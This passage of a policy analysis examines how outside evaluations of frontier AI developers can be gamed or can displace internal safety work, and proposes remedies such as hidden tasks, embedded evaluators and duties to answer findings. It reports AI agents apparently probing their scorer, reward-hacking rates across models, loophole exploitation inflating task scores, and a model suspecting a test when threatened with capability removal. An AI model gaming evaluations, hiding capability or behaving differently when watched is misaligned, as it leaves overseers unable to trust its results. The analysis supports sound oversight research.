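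The incidents also made outside evaluators more prominent. NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would expand their work with these evaluators. More access could expose more faults, but the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning against counting access itself as a safety improvement.

### Whether the repairs went beyond the reported fault

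Most of the significant findings in the Belfer Center's count had no publicly recorded effect. Where companies have described their repairs in detail, the easiest claim to establish is that they fixed the reported fault. Broader improvement is plausible when the evaluator later tried new attacks and found them harder to carry out, as the AI Security Institute did at OpenAI. It is less certain when a company reports redesigning its safeguards but nobody has published comparable measurements from before and after.

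Independent comparisons are starting to appear, but they don't yet provide that measurement. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 tests, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

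OpenAI's low rate is encouraging after an attack in which agents were apparently trying to learn how their scorer worked, and it is consistent with a successful fix. But the tracker has no figure for the model involved in July, and OpenAI may have reduced reward hacking for commercial reasons, since customers don't want software that only appears to finish its work. The scenarios may also differ from the one in which hundreds of agents could communicate.

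The tracker's results are less encouraging for biological misuse, the subject of the AI Security Institute's long collaboration with OpenAI. Gray Swan found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weakened under sustained pressure. This is consistent with the Institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards improved in 2025, because a stronger safeguard can still fail eventually, and both the models and the attacks have changed since then. Running the same new attacks on the 2025 and current safeguards would show how much of the improvement has lasted, but only OpenAI can supply the 2025 version.

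## Whether external evaluation displaces a developer's own learning

A developer that repairs a safeguard after an outside test has learned something from the test. But its staff may have learned less overall if preparing for the test kept them from investigating risks the evaluator had not thought of.

External evaluation could displace a developer's own learning in three ways. Staff may lose time for that learning, as Tarn's six cyber risk staff did. They may search only for the risks on a regulator's list, because managers ask about those risks and fund work on them. The company may also stop looking for problems or recording them if a regulator or a court could use the findings against it.

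Hiring more people would make up for lost time but do little about the other ways external evaluation can displace a developer's own learning. Six extra staff at Tarn could all end up working through the same official list, and a manager who fears what an investigation will find can cancel it even if enough people are free to carry it out.

Outside tests may instead strengthen internal safety teams. The Frontier Model Forum argues that they do, because outsiders bring expertise. An outside requirement can also help safety staff get funding and cooperation from colleagues with other priorities, and explaining a safeguard to an outsider can make staff gather facts that nobody had put together before. One company could experience both displacement and these benefits, so a few examples of either don't show which effect is larger.

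### What red teamers in China described

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Most worked at technology companies, as testers, as engineers who also tested, or as contractors. Five were university researchers. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience.

Eleven described testing that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem requires expensive rework. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders (the "blue team") win because it would save trouble later. Another contractor's team paused the sensors that fed an AI weather system. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks.

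These companies avoided unwelcome findings because of pressure from launch dates and money they had already spent, not because of an outside test. That pressure would probably have existed without any regulator.

Official requirements had a clearer effect on what some testers looked for. One participant worked on a social media platform's comment-writing bot, and each member of his team monitored a different set of banned keywords. He said their discussions stayed within the assigned keywords and had no broader goal. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He had to write prompts to see whether the chatbot reproduced any of the terms. Both accounts fit how one would expect staff to work under China's keyword rules.

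An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company would not be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She explained that violations were common, regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

Her remark is better evidence of weak enforcement than of displacement. A company with that attitude might do less about safety if there were no regulator, so the official minimum may have raised its effort. The evidence from the keyword teams is more ambiguous. The list clearly limited their work, but Ren and colleagues don't report what the same people would have done without it. Their employers might have given them a wider task or not employed them to test at all.

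Not everyone kept to a list. A product manager working on AI for schools wanted to test for misleading material that his colleagues would not normally call harmful. Staff at a company developing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to help test users who showed signs of distress.

One researcher interviewed also gave a reason to bring in outsiders. Red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model, the researcher said, tend to look for the faults that training suggests, which makes them less creative and leads them into the defenders' traps. Ren and colleagues recommend involving members of the public, who could think of different attacks.

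A study like this can show that something happens and how, but not how often. The researchers found their first participants through professional and social networks and then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). People recruited this way often know each other and may work in similar places. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 17 participants would be compatible with a true share of about 41% to 83%. Few of the participants appear to have worked on the most capable models, so their experience may differ from that of staff at a frontier developer.

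### What research on other organisations adds

Researchers have described similar patterns in other organisations for decades. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control more closely than the work itself, and that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit. His argument may become relevant to AI in Illinois. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions. An auditor could confirm that a developer had complied without finding out whether its staff were looking for the right risks.

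Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*, separated what organisations do in the name of safety from what prevents harm. Some safety work is done mainly to show other people that the organisation is safe. A developer's safety staff could therefore do more safety work while understanding their model less well.

Ebrahim (2005) raised a similar concern about charities in *Accountability Myopia*, arguing that they learn less from evaluation when they treat accountability as following rules and satisfying funders in the short term.

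Ren and colleagues draw on a theory by Bromley and Powell (2012) that suggests when such displacement is most likely. When it is hard to tell whether a practice works, organisations tend to build more complicated internal structures, keep reforming them and divert resources from their main goals. AI safety fits that condition well, because evaluators often cannot tell whether a safeguard has reduced the risk of a rare disaster.

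These works explain how displacement could occur but don't measure it in AI companies. The firmest measurement of displacement is still Jacob's, from Chicago's schools. Ren and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of AI ethics staff by Ali and colleagues, which found that the staff struggled to get attention when a launch was near and had to express their work in numbers. They also lost useful contacts and knowledge in reorganisations. A launch or a reorganisation can therefore disrupt a team's own inquiries without any outside test.

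### Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety policy

One detailed account from inside an AI developer concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. Anthropic wrote these requirements itself, so they were not an external evaluation. But they were public, and falling short would have been embarrassing, so the case offers some evidence of how staff respond to a fixed requirement.

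Anthropic replaced much of the policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the highest levels would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself, the company stresses the last reason, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

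Anthropic complained that the former tests settled too little. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The cost of meeting the tests was not among the official reasons, and Anthropic said it had introduced the safeguards for the third level, known as ASL-3, at reasonable cost.

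In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite but was writing in a personal capacity, gave reasons closer to displacement. He said some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work, for example in information security. The company had concentrated on a few measures to stop the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thought the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worried that Anthropic had invested too little in many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

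The multitask model predicts this when only some of the work counts towards a target. Karnofsky also warned that demanding policies can divert safety-minded staff from what should be their top priorities to compliance, and that people who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. He gave no figures for the time Anthropic lost.

Karnofsky was more definite about pressure on Anthropic's conclusions. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down on its own if it declared that a model had crossed certain higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, describe the same incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and largely accept the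 company's case for the change, but they offer no separate evidence of what happened inside Anthropic.

Karnofsky also described clear benefits. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized programs that screen conversations for such requests, largely because the policy required robust protection. The policy also helped teams with different managers and priorities work together to build the screening into products, handle customers' complaints and decide who could have an exemption.

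Reporting on the safeguards also helped staff learn. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the ASL-3 standard, and Karnofsky found that gathering the information gave staff a much better idea of their biggest weaknesses. When colleagues later proposed changing the safeguards, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the changes in the next update. But Karnofsky was unsure whether this kind of protection had been worth all the effort.

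He thinks the results were mixed because a requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Staff could make progress on resisting misuse, but the safeguards for the highest levels seemed unachievable without a long pause. This is a plausible explanation of one company's experience, but the requirements also differed in subject, cost and timing, which could also have affected the results.

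Karnofsky had reasons to emphasise the old policy's faults. He had argued for the rewrite for about a year, and it freed Anthropic, his employer, from what many people had understood as a promise to pause. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. But Karnofsky's admission that staff felt pressure to reach reassuring conclusions is unflattering to Anthropic, which makes it more credible than a simple complaint about cost.

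Anthropic's new policy requires regular Risk Reports, which describe the overall danger from the company's models but do not trigger a pause. Karnofsky expects that removing this consequence will make honesty easier. It may also make an alarming conclusion easier to ignore, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy leaves additional legal duties to separate documents so that it can focus on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. That could keep regulators' lists from determining all of the company's safety work, although the same staff may have to handle both the policy and the legal duties.

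### Counting evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations and put the internal share at 68%. It also traced who funded the outside evaluators. The same few evaluators appeared in different developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

The count cannot show whether external tests have displaced internal work, because it describes only one period and doesn't record why a developer ran each test. The three invented developers in the table would look identical in such a count, because each reports 25 evaluations, 17 internal (68%) and eight external.

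| Developer | Internal evaluations on topics staff chose, before outside testing | The same, after outside testing began | Internal rehearsals for outside tests | External evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 17 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| Displacement | 17 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Stronger internal team | 5 | 17 | 0 | 8 |

A count of system cards also omits anything the developer chose not to publish, and it gives an afternoon's automated test the same weight as a three-month investigation.

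In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) studied how developers and outsiders evaluate effects such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental damage. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 outside sources, and interviewed developers. They found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining in some areas, including environmental impact.

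A decline in reporting would be expected if tests for catastrophic risk had drawn attention away from social harms. But companies may have kept measuring their energy use and stopped publishing the results, perhaps for commercial reasons. The case for displacement would be stronger if reporting had fallen most at the developers that faced the most outside tests.

### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous

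How much a developer investigates may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that must show its model is safe has to look for dangers to rule them out, but it can leave that search to outsiders if they must show that the model is dangerous.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that today's evaluators have shifted the burden of proof from developers to the public. Because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree widely about how likely that is, the essay concludes that companies should have to prove that their research will not cause it. It says evaluators instead accept that development may continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. It adds that evaluators cannot certify that a system is safe, as the AI Security Institute itself concedes.

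Anthropic's experience with biological risk shows how much the burden of proof can matter. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic would have needed the safeguards throughout that period under a rule requiring proof of safety, but at no point under one requiring proof of danger.

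The same case weakens the essay's objection to evaluations in general. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, because its models did well on biology tests. Those tests could support either rule, and the company chose to treat an unclear result as a reason for more protection.

Defenders of evaluation reply that governments can hardly require tests that nobody knows how to run, so building up evaluators now makes binding law easier to pass later. They also argue that a good scaling policy would put the burden on the developer to make a convincing safety argument before each risky step. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

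Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, considers evaluations essential to safety policy but shares the worry about tests without consequences. He argues that each time a developer releases a model despite an alarming result, people get more used to ignoring such results. He also thinks evaluators have too strong an incentive to look for dramatic capabilities, which attract press coverage and can make a developer's product look impressive. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly describes current outside assessments as mostly testing what models can do. If a developer's staff followed the evaluators' priorities too closely, they could neglect how a model tends to behave or how well the company protects it from theft.

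The essay also claims that evaluation has drawn people and money away from campaigns for regulation. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved to plans built on evaluations and conditional commitments. Someone involved in METR's hiring replied that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. The critic's side answered that about half the staff had been part of the AI safety community for years. These personal estimates concern displacement across the field, not inside a developer.

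It is even less certain whether the missing campaigns would have won stricter laws. Karnofsky, replying in the same discussion, said he had seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI down immediately. If he is right, the public would have carried the burden of proof even without evaluators, because governments required so little of developers.

### Data that would settle the question

To measure displacement inside developers, researchers would need records from before and after a test was announced. The records would have to show what staff planned to investigate, how they spent their time, and which investigations they dropped and why. Researchers would also need a comparison, such as a team in the same company working on risks the test did not cover.

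Suppose Tarn's cyber staff began 12 investigations of their own choosing in the six months before the institute announced its test, and seven in the six months after. The biology staff, who faced no new test, began 12 and then 11. If the two teams would otherwise have followed the same trend, the test displaced about four cyber investigations.

Tarn could lose four investigations and still learn more with the test than without it, for example if those investigations would have uncovered one serious flaw and the institute found three that Tarn's staff had missed. So researchers would also have to record how each serious flaw was found. They should record what kind of flaw it was too, because outside evaluators cannot replace every internal inquiry. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

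If a regulator's list of risks narrows a developer's own search for risks, staff should add fewer risks of their own to the developer's internal list after the regulator publishes. Researchers could check whether this happened, and whether it happened more at companies that had to follow the regulator's list.

Findings that a company avoids making are harder to count. Researchers could ask staff in confidence whether a manager had ever told them to drop an investigation or avoid putting a problem in writing, and whether fear of a regulator was the reason. After an incident, investigators could ask whether anyone had proposed looking for that danger beforehand. Staff are unlikely to answer candidly unless they are protected from retaliation by their employer.

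## Changes in design that could reduce gaming and displacement

Evaluators and lawmakers are redesigning external tests without waiting for data on displacement. Most of the proposed changes are meant to prevent gaming. Some would also help a developer's staff learn, but others would create work that could displace the staff's own inquiries.

### Hidden tasks

SWE-bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI recommended and later audited, is a working example of a partly hidden test. Its makers at the company Scale AI divided 1,865 tasks into three sets:

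- Anyone can read the 731 public tasks.
- Another 276 tasks come from start-ups' private software. Scale AI publishes models' scores on these tasks but not the tasks themselves.
- Scale AI keeps the other 858 in reserve, so that it can later check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones.

If a developer's score rises from 20% to 80% on the public tasks but only from 20% to 50% on the private ones, half of the public gain did not carry over. That is a reason to suspect contamination or narrow practice. SWE-bench Pro uses this split to test coding skill, but an evaluator could divide a set of harmful requests in the same way.

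New tasks have exposed inflated scores before, as GSM1k did in school mathematics. Nobody appears to have measured whether developers game less when they know hidden tasks exist, so that effect is less certain.

Hidden tasks can also leak when a model runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the tasks there and the developer can record them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, therefore limits what signatories may do with evaluators' data. They need the evaluator's express permission to store or analyse inputs or outputs from external evaluations that form part of a full risk assessment, such as the one before release. They may store and analyse the results of external tests after release, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model, and they may not train their models on this material without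 permission.

The rule for tests after release lets a developer repair a reported weakness, but it may also leave a loophole. The Code defines a "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so the ban on training might not cover a small separate filter. Tarn could train a filter on the institute's requests and block requests with the same wording without making its model safer. An outsider would also struggle to check that a developer had followed either rule, because the developer holds the logs. Running the test on the evaluator's computers would avoid the leak, but the developer would have to trust the evaluator with its model's weights.

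OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators use private or newly written tasks where possible and check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Even so, a test can be only partly hidden from the developer. In OpenAI's own example, the UK's AI Security Institute devised its own attack to test the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI supplied the malicious requests.

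Keeping a test hidden takes continual work. If an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the same bank of 1,000 each round, a developer that records the tasks will have seen about 41% of the bank after five rounds. Replacing the used tasks means writing 100 good new ones each time. Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to find, because outsiders cannot read them. An independent reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement could check the tasks.

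### Random sampling and surprise

Evaluators currently tend to get less warning of a test than developers do. They often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR. Because the developer has to give them the unreleased model, they can hide what they will test but seldom when. Once the model is released, they can hide both by using an ordinary customer account.

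The case for random selection rests on theory and on the Gujarat experiment, which tested random rechecks only in combination with other changes. Unannounced inspections made little difference in the Danish hospital trial, where the results had no consequences for the hospitals.

Random sampling may be most useful for a developer's existing records. Suppose Tarn has 300 internal test reports, and 15 of them describe serious problems that its public summary leaves out. An auditor who reads 30 reports chosen at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15. The audit need not displace much work, because staff don't have to prepare anything new. The main objection is that staff may start writing less down, which would harm their own learning as well as the audit.

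### Checking the released model

Arena already asks developers to confirm that the tested and released models match. The OpenAI playbook asks evaluators to also report the model's reasoning setting, its tools and safeguards, and the "harness" (the software that runs it through a task). Such details can change the result. In one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, giving a model ten times as much text to work with improved its performance by up to 59%.

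An inspector inside the company could also compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If Tarn registers the hash of its model's weights at the time of the test, the inspector can later check that Tarn is running the same weights. But the hash would not reveal a filter added or removed outside that file, and an ordinary customer cannot compute the hash.

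Outsiders can instead send the same kinds of requests to the tested and released versions. This check can catch a missing filter but may miss a slight weakening of the safeguards. If the tested version fulfils 5% of attack requests and the released one 30%, about 40 requests to each will usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 5% and 8%, the evaluator needs about 1,050 requests to each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

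Models keep changing after release, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and a new review after any major release or serious incident. The European Commission's Code has a milder version, under which signatories must generally update their report on a model before releasing a deliberate change that undermines their case for its safety. They must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

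Repeated checks could displace other safety work. One response to a draft of the Code, filed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, argued that reporting every six months would divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It asked for updates only when a model's risks changed substantially. The objection is plausible, but it comes from a lobbying document and doesn't measure the time lost. The final Code requires a new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed.

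### The dispute over bank stress tests

A long dispute in banking shows that secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. Each year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the result helps set how much capital each bank must hold. For years it published the recession scenario but not the full models it used to calculate the losses.

The case for keeping the Federal Reserve's stress-test models secret is that a bank that knows them can move its money into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and so look safer without being safer. Banks might also all buy the same assets and replace their own view of risk with the Federal Reserve's, so one error in the models could affect the whole system.

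Banks replied that they could not plan their capital or challenge mistakes without knowing how the models worked. Leitner and Williams (2023) pointed out in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that secrecy can deter useful investment as well as gaming. A bank may avoid a loan that would benefit society because it can't tell whether the loan would make it fail the test.

The same could happen with an AI model. Suppose Tarn could earn 10 from a feature that helps network defenders, but would lose 30 if the institute's test counted the feature as dangerous. If Tarn knows that the feature will pass, Tarn adds it. If the test is secret and Tarn thinks there is a 40% chance of failing, the expected loss of 12 exceeds the gain of 10, so Tarn drops the feature. A secret test of harmful requests could encourage over-refusal in this way.

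Leitner and Williams found that a regulator that can choose the pass mark should not keep its models secret if it is sufficiently uncertain about the banks' characteristics. They also found that when failing a bank harms society, secrecy is, under some conditions, the wrong choice if the bank would lose either very much or very little by failing the test. The intuition is that secrecy makes a bank with a lot to lose too cautious and does not deter one with little to lose. Developers similarly have little to lose by failing many voluntary AI tests.

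The Federal Reserve has moved towards disclosing its stress-test models. In 2019 it began publishing more detailed descriptions of them, along with the losses they predicted on sets of hypothetical loans, so banks could learn from these examples without seeing every equation. In October 2025 it proposed to publish full documentation of the models and invite comments on major changes before using them. Whether that proposal has become the final rule still needs to be checked.

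An AI developer can train on published test questions within days, whereas a bank has to rearrange its business to exploit a known weakness in the loss models. An evaluator can still explain which risks it tests and how it scores the answers, as the Federal Reserve did in part, while keeping the tasks secret.

### Protecting the test while helping developers learn

A developer that sees only its score knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. Telling Tarn that its model fulfilled 40 of 200 attack requests is less useful than showing its staff the 40 conversations. But once they have seen those conversations, the institute can no longer use the same requests as a hidden test.

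The simplest compromise is for evaluators to release tasks after their last use. Developers could then study where their models failed, and outsiders could look for faulty tasks. The GSM1k team planned something similar, withholding its questions at first and setting conditions for releasing them later. The drawbacks are the cost of replacing the tasks and the delay. A developer may have moved on to another model by the time it sees the old tasks, and an evaluator that replaces every task can no longer directly compare scores from one year to the next. Keeping some tasks secret and in use for several years would preserve that comparison.

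An evaluator could also reveal only half of the failures before the developer retrains its model. The institute would show Tarn 20 of the 40 failed requests, chosen at random, and test the retrained model on the other 20. If the model still fulfils most of them, Tarn has probably fixed only the examples it saw. If the model refuses nearly all of them, the fix also covers requests Tarn did not see.

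Models can answer the same request differently each time, so some of the hidden 20 would not work a second time even without a repair. The institute would need to retry them on the old version for comparison. It also shouldn't withhold the only example of a serious flaw. But the method gives staff real failures to study at once and measures how broad their repair was, a measurement missing from most public accounts of repairs. No one has yet tested whether it changes what developers do.

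Separating tests for learning from tests for enforcement would reduce gaming and displacement further. In the learning test, evaluators and the developer's staff would look for weaknesses together, share everything and publish no score. For enforcement, different evaluators would later run a hidden test whose result affected the developer's reputation or right to release the model. The AI Security Institute's repeated work with OpenAI in 2025 resembled the learning test and led to repairs that went beyond single faults.

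Running separate tests for learning and enforcement would take more of everybody's time, and there may be too few experts to staff both. Developers would also withhold information if they expected the learning team to pass its notes to the enforcement team. A strict barrier between the teams would help, but evaluators who discovered an immediate danger could not reasonably keep it to themselves. Developers and evaluators would have to agree in advance which findings would go to the authorities.

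### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

AI proposals rarely go as far as the Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Illinois enacted SB 315, its frontier AI safety law, in July 2026. Under that law, the developer still hires the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the results and neither side may have any other financial interest in the other, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

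Rules against fees that depend on an audit's findings prevent an obvious bribe, but an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points. The harsh report would cost the auditor an expected $500,000 in the next year alone. This pressure would be weaker if a public body chose the auditor or if the developer could not end the contract early.

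*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It also recommends urgent research into other ways to pay auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have relevant experience but also stand to benefit if the field grows.

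The main objection to stricter independence is that too few people are qualified. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts in the field have probably met during their careers. METR disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because they let it use their models for free.

Personal ties can also damage trust in an evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese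 developers could review each other's models instead, but competitors also have reasons to find fault or to hide what they know.

### How deep access should go

An evaluator that sees only a model's answers may misread a good score. In a test described in the OpenAI playbook, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning records showed that it at least moderately suspected a test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the samples without the threat. Access to these records therefore gave Apollo a reason for caution that it could not have found in the score alone.

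In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed its attempts and removed the successes that came from exploiting loopholes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Evaluators could learn more by examining a company's development process and controls as well as its model. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to embedding outside evaluators and giving them employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every AI agent it runs internally. Apollo has taken steps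 to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors first examine how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models pursue the intended goals. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

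The AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that drafted the voluntary evaluation standard, also published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for each company to have several embedded evaluation organisations with full control over what they write. These organisations should be free to report disagreements with each other and with the company's staff, and should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture appears to fall short of the last condition, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products.

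Access is not evidence, as the Brookings title puts it, because an evaluator could spend months inside Tarn and attend its meetings without being able to say whether its safeguards work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, if Tarn claims that it monitors all its internal agents, an evaluator could choose 100 agent sessions at random and check that each appears in the monitoring records. If none is missing, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that Tarn monitors at least 97% of its sessions. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would recognise an attack.

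*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state, on a four-level scale, how much confidence their work supports. The lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest as an early goal for the leading developers.

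Deeper access could help reveal displacement, because an embedded evaluator could see which investigations staff had planned and dropped. It could also cause displacement if staff spent too long explaining their work. Evaluators who share an office with staff may come to sympathise with them, and each additional person with access is a security risk. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a second response in the German lobby register to a draft of the Code, opposed an emphasis on inside access to models. It preferred a flexible approach that could include outside contributions to the developer's own tests. That would be less disruptive, but the developer would control what outsiders could learn.

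### A duty to answer findings

The Belfer Center found a publicly documented response to only about one in seven significant risks. A duty to answer would require the developer to say, by a deadline, whether it had repaired each fault, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, and why. The evaluator could then test any repair. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some advice on gpt-oss, which suggests that developers could meet such a duty.

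Signatories to the European Commission's Code must explain in their reports to the EU's AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed with a model. They must also include any available outside reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and let the evaluators control publication. But signatories can explain the overall decision without addressing each finding.

A duty to answer evaluators' findings would probably take developers little effort when there are few. With hundreds of minor findings, staff could spend so much time on replies that they have less for repairs, so the duty should be limited to serious risks. A detailed public answer could also help attackers before the repair is ready, so the developer could give the full answer to the regulator first and publish a version later. No experiment shows that such a duty would lead to more repairs, but it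 would at least let outsiders see whether a developer disputed a finding or ignored it.

### Reporting problems without punishment

Aviation has made people less afraid to report problems by separating some reporting from punishment. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes details that could identify them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

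The whistleblower protections in AI rules mostly protect employees from their own employers. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whoever files a report gets monthly updates, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries. Covered employees can also call a state hotline. The EU Code lists active reporting channels and a ban on retaliation as signs of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter also recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers to reach the AI Office.

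These measures do less to reduce a company's own fear of regulators. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is weaker protection than aviation regulators' promise to waive a penalty. A regulator could offer AI developers a similar promise for faults that they find themselves, report promptly and repair before anyone is harmed. It would still have to punish concealment, because otherwise a careless company could ignore its faults until an outsider was about to find them.

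OpenAI has published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts are good but depend only on the companies' goodwill.

Independent researchers also need protection. Speakers at a 2024 workshop called for a legal "safe harbour" for people who test AI models in good faith, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). They noted that security researchers who look for software flaws already have legal protections and rewards. The EU Code now forbids signatories to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. Developers can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days. The main risk is that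 someone could use research as cover for an attack, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting only those who follow established good practice.

### What current rules require

Illinois's audit requirement will not apply before 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will assess a large developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. Such an audit is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

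California's frontier AI law, the TFAIA, requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Binding duty to describe the use of outsiders | Voluntary, with no penalties |
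| Outside check | Tests of models for systemic risks, with exceptions | Yearly audit of compliance and internal controls | No required audit | Auditor or evaluator, with the content of the check left open |
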